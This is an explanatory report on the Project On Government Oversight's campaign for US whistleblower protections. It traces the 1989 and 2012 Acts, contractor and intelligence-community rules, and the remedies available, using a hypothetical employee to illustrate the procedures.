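# The Project On Government Oversight's campaign for whistleblower protections

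## What is POGO, and how does US law protect government whistleblowers?

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit watchdog group in Washington, D.C. Its staff investigate waste, corruption and abuse of power in the US federal government, and much of their information comes from whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing they have seen at work. POGO also lobbies for laws that forbid employers to punish them. According to POGO's *The 25th Anniversary of the Whistleblower Protection Act*, the group and its partners spent more than a decade pressing for what became the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, and it has sought similar rights for contractors' staff and intelligence workers.

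POGO's investigations rely heavily on whistleblowers, so it works to get them enforceable protection, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Project on Government Oversight (US)*.

### From the Pentagon to the whole government

Dina Rasor started the group in February 1981 as the Project on Military Procurement, an arm of the National Taxpayers Legal Fund. The Reagan administration was beginning a large military build-up, and Rasor examined what the money bought. According to Truthout's *Dina Rasor*, the Project used a network of sources inside the Pentagon to expose failures in the M-1 tank, the B-1 bomber and the cruise missile. It also publicized a $7,600 coffee brewer, a $670 armrest for a cargo plane and, most famously, a $436 hammer. These prices overstate the cost of the objects themselves, because government accounting rules added a share of a whole project's overhead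 to each item.

Accounts of POGO's founding differ. In her 2020 congressional testimony, *The State of Whistleblower Protections and Ideas for Reform*, Hempowicz, POGO's director of public policy, said that Pentagon whistleblowers founded the group after they reported concerns internally and met inaction and retaliation. Hedtler-Gaudette (2024), in *Testimony on DOD Waste and Inefficiency*, told Congress that the founders were a group of former Defense Department officials. The Washington Examiner's profile of Brian, who became executive director in 1993, *Danielle Brian’s POGO is constantly poking, prodding, exposing government waste and fraud*, names Rasor as the founder. In the same profile, however, Brian says that Pentagon insiders set up the organization as a voice for whistleblowers, who could then expose waste without risking their careers.

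These accounts are consistent if the insiders wanted an outlet and Rasor built and ran it. POGO has not left her out of its history, since she helped tell the origin story at its 35th anniversary event. Still, "founded by Pentagon whistleblowers" is a convenient description to use in testimony on whistleblower law, and it is probably best read as shorthand.

In 1990 the group took its present name and extended its work to the whole federal government. The expansion nearly failed, and when Brian took over in 1993 she had one other employee. Then a whistleblower gave POGO a draft report on the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator that the Energy Department was building in Texas. The draft came from the department's inspector general, the official who audits and investigates the agency from within. POGO passed it to the press, and Congress cancelled the project that year.

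The inspector general found inadequate documentation for $203 million, or 40 percent of the collider's spending to that point. A separate set of questionable expenses, worth about $500,000, included the parties, lunches and plants. The Washington Examiner profile wrongly said that 40 percent of the project's money had gone on office plants, parties and other frivolities. The collider was already in trouble when POGO helped to end it. The House had voted against it the year before, as its estimated cost climbed from $4.4 billion to $12 billion. Agents from the inspector general's office then came to POGO's door and demanded to know its sources.

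### What POGO does, and what it leaves to lawyers

POGO's basic method has not changed much. Insiders send documents, or tell its investigators which ones to request under the Freedom of Information Act so that the source doesn't have to hand anything over. The investigators then try to verify the problem and measure its extent. POGO tells prospective sources that if its investigators decline a case, they may still refer the person to a congressional office, a reporter or another watchdog. They decline many cases, and *Send Us a Tip* rules out one-time incidents unless they represent a systemic problem in the federal government or its contractors. POGO promises never to publish a tipster's identity without permission, and it warns federal employees not to contact it from government equipment.

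A small newsroom, POGO Investigates, now handles the reporting. POGO describes its work as separate from and independent of the policy and advocacy work. On the advocacy side, POGO's staff testify, write to agencies and members of Congress, and lobby for bills. They also teach. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Project On Government Oversight* (2010) describes a monthly training series for congressional staff, with sessions on running an investigation and on working with insiders. Its honorary chairs included Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Senator Carl Levin, the Democrat who had sponsored the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. To interest congressional aides in a stalled whistleblower bill POGO even put on a film festival, and one screening, with Daniel Ellsberg of the Pentagon Papers on the panel, drew 400 people. (Carnegie had given POGO $850,000, so its warm assessment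 of the group's influence deserves some discount. The description of the activities is useful all the same.)

POGO does not represent whistleblowers in legal proceedings. This is its main difference from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group founded in 1977 that is easily confused with it. The Government Accountability Project takes whistleblowers on as clients at a greatly reduced rate, or for free if they are out of work. Attorney-client privilege covers its communications with them, even while they are only applying for help. POGO promises anonymity to people who bring it tips and may investigate what they report, but they need a lawyer from somewhere else.

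The Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in Government* (2020) warns that a reporter or public interest group may value the information without appreciating the risk to its source. As a law firm for whistleblowers, the Government Accountability Project has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is fair. It and POGO still work together. They wrote a survival guide for government employees with Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility in 2002 and updated it in 2019. The Government Accountability Project also says it helped draft, campaign for or defend every federal whistleblower law in force in 2020, so POGO cannot take sole credit for any of them.

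### One employee's path through the 1989 Act

Congress first wrote substantial protection for federal whistleblowers into the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, but it did not work well. During the debate on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, Senator Carl Levin cited surveys in which 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. Among those who kept silent, the share who gave fear of reprisal as the reason had risen from 20 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 1983. The Congressional Research Service's legal overview, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), describes the system that followed.

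Ruth Keller is a budget analyst at the Interior Department. In March she notices that her division has paid a contractor $2 million for repairs that nobody made, and she reports it to the department's inspector general.

The law protects Keller's disclosure if she reasonably believes it shows that someone broke a law, rule or regulation, abused their authority, or was guilty of gross mismanagement or gross waste of public money. It also protects her if she reasonably believes it reveals a danger to the public's health or safety that is both specific and substantial. She can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew what she knew could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The Act would not ordinarily cover her if she merely thought the repair program was a foolish use of money, because that is a disagreement over policy. She could give the information to a newspaper unless a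 statute specifically barred its release or an executive order made it secret for reasons of defense or foreign affairs. In those cases, she would have to take it to an authorized recipient, such as the inspector general.

The inspector general can investigate the payments and any reprisal that follows, but can only recommend a remedy and cannot order the department to give Keller her job back.

In April her division chief learns of the report. In May he moves her to a post with almost no duties and gives her a poor evaluation. Both are "personnel actions", the harms that the Act covers, which range from decisions about pay and promotion to any other significant change in duties or working conditions. Courts have repeatedly held that the loss of a security clearance is not a personnel action, although many employees lose their jobs as a result. A retaliatory investigation is not a personnel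 action in itself either.

Keller next files a complaint with the **Office of Special Counsel**, an independent agency that investigates and prosecutes retaliation against civilian federal employees. (It is separate from the special counsels whom the Justice Department appoints for sensitive criminal cases.) The office has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe retaliation occurred. Meanwhile, it can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to freeze her reassignment for 45 days, and the Board can extend the freeze. If the office finds in her favor, it recommends that the department take corrective action. Cases that end well for the employee are usually settled by negotiation at this stage. If the department refuses, the office cannot compel it and has to petition the Board.

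The Merit Systems Protection Board is the body that can order a remedy. It has three members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and it needs two of them to issue final rulings. Keller can file with the Board on her own if the Special Counsel closes her case, or if 120 days pass without a commitment to seek a remedy for her. This individual right of action was among the main innovations of the 1989 law. If the Special Counsel drops her case, the Board may not hold that decision against her. An administrative judge hears the evidence first, and either side can then ask the full Board to review the result.

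If the division chief had fired Keller, she could have skipped the Special Counsel, because employees can appeal removals, suspensions of more than 14 days, and cuts in grade or pay directly to the Board and raise whistleblowing as a defense. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* that in July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, finalized four rules that together move several types of adverse action appeals from the Board to itself.

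**The burdens of proof.** Before the Board, the case turns on two questions, and a different party has to answer each.

Keller must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that her disclosure was a contributing factor in what happened to her. A contributing factor is anything that, alone or with other factors, tends to affect the outcome in any way. Before 1989, employees had to show that whistleblowing was a "significant", "motivating" or even "predominant" factor, which is far harder when only the boss knows the motive. Keller can use circumstantial evidence that the chief knew of her report and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to connect the two. A gap of one month should be short enough. Congress added the provision on circumstantial evidence in 1994, and it appears in the current statute in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization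 and Employees*.

The burden then passes to the department, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This standard is higher than Keller's, because the evidence has to leave the judge with a firm belief. If the department says it moved her in a reorganization, the Board will weigh how strong the evidence for that is, how much motive the officials had to retaliate, and how they treated similar employees who had reported nothing. The department would probably win if it had a plan from January that also moved three of her colleagues, and would probably lose if it had only a memo from June about Keller alone. Both burdens were in the original text of the law, which is in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*.

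If Keller wins, the Board can restore her to her old position and award her back pay, attorney's fees, and compensation for medical costs and other foreseeable losses.

A whistleblower who loses before the Board can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a specialized court in Washington. The judges do not rehear the evidence, and they uphold the Board's decision unless it was arbitrary, legally wrong or unsupported by substantial evidence. But they also decide what the Act means, and until 2012 almost every whistleblower appeal in the country went to their court. When the court read "disclosure" narrowly, employees across the country lost protection, and no other appeals court could disagree. Undoing those readings became a central aim of the 2012 Act.

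A jury never hears Keller's case. Hempowicz told the House subcommittee that federal employees are the only major part of the American workforce without the right to a jury trial, and POGO wants them to be able to bypass the Board and go to court. One federal court has called the arrangement a "procedural obstacle course", and the Congressional Research Service quotes the phrase without disputing it.

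### Who falls outside

Keller's rights depend on who employs her. If she did the same work for a private contractor, the 1989 Act would not cover her, and she would have to rely on separate statutes that Congress later passed for contractors' employees.

The Act also leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and several more intelligence bodies, and the president can exclude other agencies whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Their employees have separate protections, but the Special Counsel and the Board don't enforce them. Hempowicz said these employees could turn only to inspectors general, whose recommendations the head of the agency could disregard.

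The Military Whistleblower Protection Act sets up a third system, for members of the armed forces. The Defense Department's civilian staff mostly have the same rights as Keller. In the military system too, an inspector general investigates and the service's own leadership decides on the remedy. When Hempowicz testified, the burden of proof also fell on the service member rather than the employer, so the service member had to prove that the punishment would not have happened without the disclosure. If the evidence about Keller's reorganization were evenly balanced, she would win as a civilian because the department had not met its burden, but she would have lost under the military rules of that time.

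## What did the 2012 Act change for federal employees, and has it worked?

The Government Accountability Project's *After 13 Year Campaign, S. 743 Sent to President's Desk* reports that the Federal Circuit decided 229 federal whistleblower appeals on the merits from October 1994 to May 2012 and ruled for the employee in 3. The group was campaigning against the court's rulings at the time. A low success rate is not surprising in itself, because employees who win or settle earlier have no reason to appeal, and the judges defer to the Merit Systems Protection Board on the facts. The court did more damage through its interpretations of the law, which were binding in other employees' cases.

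The 1989 Act protected "any disclosure" of certain kinds of wrongdoing. *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reviewed the rulings that had narrowed this protection. In *Horton v. Department of the Navy* (1995), the court held that employees were not protected when they complained to the wrongdoer. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), it denied protection to a compliance inspector who had reported farms for breaking the rules, because reporting them was part of his job. In *Meuwissen v. Department of Interior* (2000), it excluded disclosures of information that was already known. Ruth Keller, the budget analyst in the earlier example, would have had a weak claim to protection if she had raised the missing repairs with the person who approved the payment, or if checking such payments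 was one of her normal duties.

A 1999 decision went further. Employees needed only a "reasonable belief" that they had seen wrongdoing, but the court presumed that officials do their duty properly. To overcome that presumption, the court required "irrefragable" (indisputable) proof, which few whistleblowers have when they first speak up.

Congress had tried to correct the Board and the court in 1994, when a House committee complained of the Board's inability to understand that "any" means "any", but the attempt failed. The judges were cautious because they thought managers would struggle to do their jobs if every employee in an ordinary workplace dispute could claim to be a whistleblower, and the Senate committee took that concern seriously.

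### The campaign

The Make It Safe Coalition, a cross-party network of groups that included POGO, spent more than a decade on a bill to overturn these rulings. The bill's main obstacle in the Senate was the secret hold, which let a single senator stop a bill anonymously. According to the Government Accountability Project, holds blocked the reform in 2004, 2006 and 2008. They blocked it again in the last hours of the session in December 2010, after both chambers had passed a version.

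After the 2010 hold, the radio program *On the Media* asked listeners to call their senators and find out who was responsible. WNYC Studios, which produced the program, reported that hundreds of calls narrowed the search to two senators, who both refused to comment. Tom Devine, the Government Accountability Project's legal director, told the program that the offices behind the hold had promised not to place another.

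Senator Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, reintroduced the bill in April 2011. *Major Reversal* (Orr 2011) reported that the House oversight committee removed jury trials from its version that November in a party-line vote. POGO spent 21 months trying to save jury trials and the protections for intelligence workers. Its staff met members of Congress and their aides, helped whistleblowers get a hearing and sought press coverage. Angela Canterbury, POGO's director of public policy, wrote in *Déjà Vu—Again—for Whistleblowers* that these efforts were "all to no avail". She had heard from the start that neither reform could pass the House, and eventually that the bill would certainly fail with them in it.

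An attempt to pass the reduced bill on the last day before the 2012 election recess failed. Canterbury had heard that this was partly because intelligence officials objected to sections that were no longer in it. She thought the bill was unlikely to pass during one of the brief formal sessions over the recess. But the House approved it unanimously on September 28, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012). The Senate followed in November, and President Obama signed it on November 27, 2012.

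The House cut the bill considerably. It removed the right of some whistleblowers to take their cases to a federal district court and a jury, the title on intelligence workers and security clearances, and a new procedure for giving classified information to Congress. It also shortened an experiment with other appeals courts from five years to two.

### Whose law was it?

Several groups claim a large part in the result. The Government Accountability Project says it "spearheaded" the effort, leading a coalition of hundreds of groups, and it coordinated the Make It Safe Coalition. The National Whistleblower Center, a separate advocacy group, said that lawyers working with it for free had played "an instrumental role". Wilmoth (2012), in *Federal Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act Becomes Law*, credited two of those lawyers with blocking three "poison pills". These would have let the Board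 dismiss cases without a hearing, repealed protections for FBI whistleblowers, and let agencies fire people for reporting "minor" violations of law.

The Senate bill would have allowed jury trials and let the Merit Systems Protection Board dismiss cases without a hearing. The House removed both provisions. The National Whistleblower Center counted the removal of the Board's new power as a victory. POGO listed it among the changes that secured the House's agreement, but regretted the loss of jury trials.

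In POGO's *Advocates Laud President Obama's Signing of Federal Whistleblower Reforms*, a joint statement with eight other groups, the American Federation of Government Employees was especially pleased that the law covered airport security officers. Akaka wrote the bill, and Representative Todd Platts, a Pennsylvania Republican, had sponsored the House version for more than a decade. Devine also praised the staff of Representative Darrell Issa, the Republican who helped get the bill through the House.

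All of these accounts come from people with an interest in claiming credit, but the Government Accountability Project probably deserves the most among the outside groups, since it ran the coalition. POGO was one of the coalition's main lobbyists, and its part in the final two years is well documented. However, none of these accounts traces a particular clause to POGO, and the two reforms it fought hardest for did not survive.

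### What the Act changed

The most important changes concern what counts as a protected disclosure. The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* replaced "a violation" of law with "any violation". Under the Act, employees also no longer lose protection because they reported to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing, repeated something others had already revealed, or made the disclosure off duty, without putting it in writing, or long after the event.

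An employee's motive no longer matters either, so someone who reports a boss out of spite has the same protection as any other whistleblower, provided the belief is reasonable. Hempowicz cited this rule in 2020, when critics wanted the intelligence whistleblower on Ukraine named so they could judge that person's bias.

The Act only partly undoes *Willis*. People whose job is to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, are now protected for what they report as part of their normal duties, but they must also prove that the agency acted with a retaliatory motive. The Senate committee reasoned that bosses have to judge auditors by their reports. If an auditor misses obvious fraud and gets a poor evaluation, the evaluation is in a sense "because of" the auditor's disclosures, and the ordinary rule would forbid it. An auditor who is punished for refusing to water down a report can still win.

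Congress also replaced the requirement of irrefragable proof with a test of what a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude. An employee can now use substantial evidence to rebut the presumption that officials behave properly, according to FindLaw's *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 Becomes Law*. The Board can no longer hear the agency's defense first and decide the case before the employee presents evidence of retaliation, as it sometimes did.

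The Act added compensatory damages for employees who win their cases, which can cover harm from a retaliatory investigation. It also let employees who lose before the Board take their cases to the other federal appeals courts, at first as a two-year experiment. Congress later extended the experiment and made it permanent in 2018.

The **anti-gag rule** bars agencies from imposing or enforcing a nondisclosure agreement or similar policy unless it states that employees keep their rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, and to use other whistleblower protections. Senator Charles Grassley had attached a similar condition to the annual spending bills for 24 years. The 2012 Act made it permanent and gave employees a remedy.

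The Act let the Office of Special Counsel file court briefs in support of whistleblowers and made it easier to discipline managers who retaliate. The office now has to show only that the disclosure was a significant motivating factor in the manager's action, even if there were other factors, and it no longer has to pay the manager's legal fees if it loses.

The Act also covered about 40,000 airport screeners, protected employees who report the censorship of government research, and required inspectors general to appoint an ombudsman to teach staff about their rights.

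### The anti-gag rule in practice

Compliance with the anti-gag rule is easy to check, because an auditor can read the forms. Hempowicz told a House subcommittee in 2017 that Grassley's office had examined 15 agencies in 2014 and found only the Treasury fully compliant (*Written Testimony of POGO's Elizabeth Hempowicz on Five Years Later*). She testified days after reports that the new administration had told staff at several agencies to stop communicating with outsiders. One memo reportedly barred Health and Human Services staff from sending "any correspondence to public officials". She said such an order would break the law if it lacked the required statement, though she conceded that only leaked information about the orders was available.

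Inspectors general have since found similar gaps elsewhere. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the agency's agreements with federal employees did not comply. Accounting Today's *IRS urged to do more to protect whistleblowers despite NDA* reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general concluded that the Internal Revenue Service needed to do more to let employees report fraud despite their nondisclosure agreements.

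The most detailed audit concerns the National Security Agency (NSA). The 2012 Act doesn't cover the NSA, but Grassley's older condition, which is still in the yearly spending law, does. In August 2026 the NSA Office of the Inspector General published *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026). Nobody could give the office's staff a list of the agency's agreements, so they searched internal databases for words such as "nondisclosure". They found five agreements that the NSA had written itself. The one that new employees sign had some language on whistleblowing but not the current required text, and the other four didn't mention whistleblowers. Another five documents implied a duty of secrecy but weren't labeled as nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the required text. So did the template for the electronic forms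 that people accept before they see certain restricted programs.

After an inquiry from Grassley, the inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had already warned the NSA about possible violations, but the agency had not made the necessary changes. The NSA has now accepted all three recommendations, which were to create a process for checking agreements, put someone in charge of it, and fix the existing documents.

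The missing sentences do not take away anyone's rights. NSA employees also get annual whistleblower training, and two secrecy forms that new employees sign, both from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had the correct text. These audits check paperwork, so they can't show how many people kept quiet because of the missing sentences. Still, the rule just requires agencies to copy a paragraph into a form. So many have failed to do this that it is hard to be confident about the more demanding parts of the law.

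The dispute has since moved from old forms to a standard nondisclosure agreement that the Office of Personnel Management proposed for federal workers in 2026. The proposal drew more than 30,000 comments, according to Wagner's *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (2026). The National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Opposes OPM's Proposed NDA for Federal Employees* (2026) argues that the plan violates both the Whistleblower Protection Act and the First Amendment. Government Executive (2026) reported criticism from both parties over the potential chilling effect.

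The anti-gag rule might not stop such a plan, because it permits nondisclosure agreements that carry the required statement. An employee who has just signed a broad promise of secrecy may not put much trust in that statement's reassurance. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that Virginia Democrats introduced a bill in September, while the administration was still considering the idea, that would let whistleblowers sue if their agencies disciplined them for breaking such agreements.

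### The Special Counsel and the Board

The best evidence that the Act has worked comes from the Office of Special Counsel, which obtained 233 favorable actions in fiscal 2015 for 175 employees who had complained of retaliation. Hempowicz called this a 264 percent increase from 2011, which implies about 64 favorable actions that year.

It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the Act. The figure does not show how many people complained or how much each of them got. The office also had a new head, Carolyn Lerner, and Hempowicz herself stressed how much that mattered. Under Scott Bloch, who left before the Act passed, favorable actions had fallen by 60 percent, and POGO had accused him of closing hundreds of whistleblower files without investigating them. If leadership could make that much difference under the old law, it presumably could under the new one.

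The office's leadership has since been unstable. President Trump fired Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger in 2025, and the office had no permanent head until the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis shortly before its August 2026 recess. The Senate confirmed him and other nominees together by 51 votes to 47, according to FEDmanager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies*.

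The Board has been a worse problem. In January 2017 it fell to one member, which left it without the quorum it needed to issue final rulings or settle what the new Act meant. By January 2020 it had no members, and more than 2,000 cases were waiting. Hempowicz called the situation "disastrous" and told the House that the Special Counsel could no longer get a retaliatory firing or transfer frozen during an investigation, because only Board members could grant the request.

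Her account needs qualifying because, according to Mondaq, administrative judges can keep hearing cases without a quorum, and their decisions become final and can be appealed in court if neither side asks the Board for review. An employee who lost could therefore skip the Board and go to court. But if an employee won and the agency petitioned the Board, the case joined the queue, so the vacancies did the most harm to some of the employees with the strongest claims.

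The Senate restored the Merit Systems Protection Board's quorum in 2022, but it lasted about three years. In 2025 Trump removed Cathy Harris, a Democratic member, and Raymond Limon retired, which left Henry Kerner as the only member. By September, about 1,300 petitions were pending. The Senate confirmed James Woodruff in October. He is now chairman, and Kerner is vice chairman. Both are Republicans, and the third seat, which cannot go to another Republican, is empty.

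With two members, the Board has a quorum only when both take part. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) reported in April that since October the Board had declined to rule on nearly half of the cases challenging administrative actions. In about 40 percent of workers' appeals of judges' decisions, one member had recused himself, leaving the other unable to act.

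### POGO's remedies and the objections to them

POGO's main proposal is still the jury trial. Hempowicz pointed out that even contractors' employees, who have traditionally had weaker protection, already have a right to one. POGO also wants interim relief, which would temporarily protect employees from the firing or demotion during the case if they could show at the outset that retaliation was likely. Hempowicz conceded that jury trials might take years too, and few people can wait that long without a salary.

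POGO has also asked Congress to require punishment for managers who retaliate, while allowing them to defend themselves and appeal. Its model was a law for the Department of Veterans Affairs that set a minimum unpaid suspension of 12 days. At other agencies, Hempowicz said, an employee might win a case and then see the manager receive a bonus.

The main objection to jury trials is the longstanding one that they would burden managers. In 2012 the Senate committee answered that employees must make a credible claim on each element of their case before they get a hearing, and that judges can penalize abuse of the process. But even this sympathetic committee offered court access only to certain whistleblowers, and only for a five-year test period.

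Interim relief could delay legitimate changes at an agency, a problem POGO's testimony does not really address. Keller could make her initial case from timing alone. She might then get her old job back before the department had presented its January reorganization plan, and if the plan was genuine, the department would have to put off a legitimate change until the case ended. That delay may be justified given how long cases take, but Congress would need to decide how strong the initial case must be.

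A narrower bill from Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would let employees go to court only when the Board is backlogged. Government Executive's *Federal employee appeals board gets quorum after Senate confirms new member* (2025) suggested that Woodruff's arrival might weaken the argument for the bill. The recusals since then have strengthened that argument, but because the bill is aimed at backlogs, it might not help an employee whose case the Board has formally declined to decide.

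## How far did protection extend to contractors and intelligence workers?

Contractors' employees won the right to a jury trial, which POGO could not get for federal employees, through defense authorization acts, the yearly laws that set defense policy. According to POGO's *Busting the Myth of Whistleblower Protections for IC Contractors*, the act for fiscal 2008 let employees of Defense Department contractors, including those at the National Security Agency (NSA), take retaliation claims to a federal district court and a jury. The 2009 stimulus law gave similar rights to contract employees paid with stimulus money, including those at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

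The joint council of federal inspectors general proposed extending these rights permanently to all government contractors. Senator Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, added such an amendment to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2013, and most of it survived in the final act. Section 827 strengthened the rules for defense contractors. Section 828 created a four-year pilot program for the contractors and grantees of other agencies, which Congress made permanent in 2016.

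For defense work, the changes took effect on July 1, 2013, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Enhancements to DoD Contractor Whistleblower Protections*. They extended protection to subcontractors' employees and to reports made to courts, grand juries and company officials who handle misconduct. They also barred companies from using nondisclosure agreements to take these rights away. Congress extended protection to employees of defense grantees in December 2014.

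### A contractor's route to a jury

Suppose Ruth Keller works for a company that manages building repairs for the Interior Department, and she discovers that it has billed $2 million for repairs nobody made. Section 828 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2013* (2012) protects contractor employees like her who report wrongdoing. It covers roughly the same kinds of wrongdoing as the 1989 Act and also requires the employee to reasonably believe that the wrongdoing occurred. But mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law count only if they relate to a federal contract or grant, whereas a federal employee can report any violation of law.

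The law protects contractor employees for reporting misconduct to fewer people than federal employees can. It covers reports to members of Congress and committee staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts and grand juries, and people at the employee's own company whose job is to deal with misconduct. It doesn't cover reports to a newspaper, which are often protected when a federal employee makes them.

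If the company demotes Keller, she has three years to complain to the department's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate and report, or up to 360 if she agrees. The head of the department then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and cover her legal costs. If the company ignores the order, the department must take the company to court.

If the department refuses to help, or 210 days pass without an order, Keller can sue the company in federal district court, and either side can ask for a jury. The court considers the case afresh but can take the inspector general's conclusions into account. The burdens of proof are the same as in federal employees' cases. If she filed her complaint on June 1, she could sue by the end of December, unless she had agreed to an extension. She would probably spend those months in the lesser job, because section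 828 has no equivalent of the 45-day freeze that the Office of Special Counsel can seek for a federal employee.

Section 828 also leaves a gap when a federal official orders the retaliation. A company may not retaliate at an official's request unless the request is an order that the official has authority to give and that leaves the company no choice. If an Interior official ordered the company to take Keller off the project, the company might have a defense, and Keller would have no claim against the official under section 828.

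The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would address these gaps. POGO and the rest of the Make It Safe Coalition endorsed it in a letter of July 18, 2025, Government Executive reported. The coalition wrote that Congress had not updated the contractor law for almost a decade, and blamed this for taxpayers "getting fleeced". That probably overstates the effect of one statute, though the gaps are real. In POGO's *Watchdog Applauds Congress’ Decision to Protect Whistleblowers*, its senior policy counsel, Joe Spielberger, said the bill would bar officials from ordering retaliation, protect contractors who refuse illegal orders, and widen the definition of a whistleblower.

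The House passed its version by voice vote on July 20, 2026, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The Senate had passed a different version, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text. The House debated the Senate's bill on November 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported that the ayes won the voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that the House lacked a quorum. This objection is a routine way to force a recorded vote, which the House postponed.

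Ten days earlier, an executive order had required contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts. Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, quoted Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, who called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She added that whistleblower law would not protect the companies, because it covers reprisals for disclosing misconduct, not the loss of a contract for answering Congress. Keller could still take her evidence to a congressional committee herself, but her employer would have more reason to object.

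### The exception for intelligence contractors

The 2013 act left out the intelligence agencies. It also excluded disclosures by their contractors' employees if the information concerned an intelligence agency's activities or the employees learned it while working for one. House and Senate negotiators made this change in the final talks on the bill, removing rights that NSA contractors had held since the fiscal 2008 act.

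POGO's papers differ on which year's act negotiators removed the rights from. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Hempowicz*, Hempowicz (2017) told the House that it was the act for fiscal 2012. POGO's other papers give fiscal 2013, which is correct because that year's act contains the exclusion.

POGO argued for restoring the rights in a letter to congressional leaders with 49 other groups, from the American Civil Liberties Union to Gun Owners of America. Opponents had predicted that access to the courts would lead to leaks of national secrets and a flood of suits by intelligence whistleblowers. The groups replied that contractors' employees, including some from the intelligence agencies, had filed only 25 suits under the defense provision from 2008 through 2012, and that nobody had alleged a leak. They added that intelligence workers had been able to bring fraud suits under the False Claims Act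 since 1986, also without reported harm.

The figure of 25 lawsuits is a good answer to the fear that there would be too many. It is less useful for judging the risk of leaks, because the letter didn't say how many of the suits involved intelligence work, and a handful of cases would be weak evidence. The number of suits also can't confirm the letter's claim that the old protections had deterred waste.

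POGO's best-known example is Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. About six months after the negotiators removed the rights, he gave journalists documents on the government's mass surveillance. POGO quoted him as saying that he had read the laws and knew no whistleblower protections would cover him. POGO argues that contractors without protection can either keep quiet or leak.

The Snowden example is weaker than it looks, because the 2013 changes took effect on July 1, mainly for new and modified contracts, and his disclosures appeared in June. If the exclusion followed the same timetable, the older rights were still formally in force when he went to the press. They probably would not have helped him much, because his complaint was about surveillance programs. Contractor law mostly protects reports about contracts, and it has never protected leaks to journalists. POGO's narrower point, that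 he would have had almost no protection if he had gone to his supervisor, is more convincing. Reports to company officials gained protection only through the 2013 changes, which excluded intelligence work.

Congress restored some protection in January 2018, in a law that renewed the government's surveillance powers, but POGO had asked for more. In 2017 it complained that an earlier House bill, the USA Liberty Act, banned retaliation against intelligence contractors but gave them no way to enforce the ban. POGO then endorsed an amendment with "a clear right for a whistleblower to challenge retaliation".

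The enacted law protects employees of intelligence contractors from retaliation but apparently doesn't let them take a claim to a jury. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*, a Congressional Research Service report (DeVine, 2021), describes the law's ban on retaliatory firings, demotions and clearance decisions but mentions no right to sue. In a letter to the intelligence committees, POGO (2019) and six other groups noted that the statute left enforcement to the president.

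### Inspectors general who can only recommend

Intelligence agencies' own employees started from a worse position. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, despite its name, contained no specific protection against retaliation. It created a procedure for telling Congress about an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity involving classified information, or a false statement to Congress.

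The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must tell the agency head first and follow instructions on handling secrets. No court can review any of these steps.

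A 2010 law added a general ban on reprisals against people who complain to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. President Obama went further on October 10, 2012, with Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which forbade retaliation against intelligence employees and barred agencies across the government from using security clearances to punish whistleblowers. The House had already removed similar protections from the 2012 Act, a removal that POGO (2013) attributed to the House Intelligence Committee's objections.

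In *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, Canterbury praised Obama for the directive but said it was "not a panacea". Since then, POGO has complained mainly about who makes the final decision.

If Keller were a budget analyst at the CIA and her division chief sidelined her for the same report, the agency's inspector general could investigate, find retaliation and recommend that she get her old post back. The director would have to "carefully consider" the recommendation but could refuse it. Keller could then ask for an External Review Panel, made up of the intelligence community's inspector general and two others. Even if the panel agreed with her, it could only make a recommendation to the director, who would have 90 days to report what the agency had done and could refuse again.

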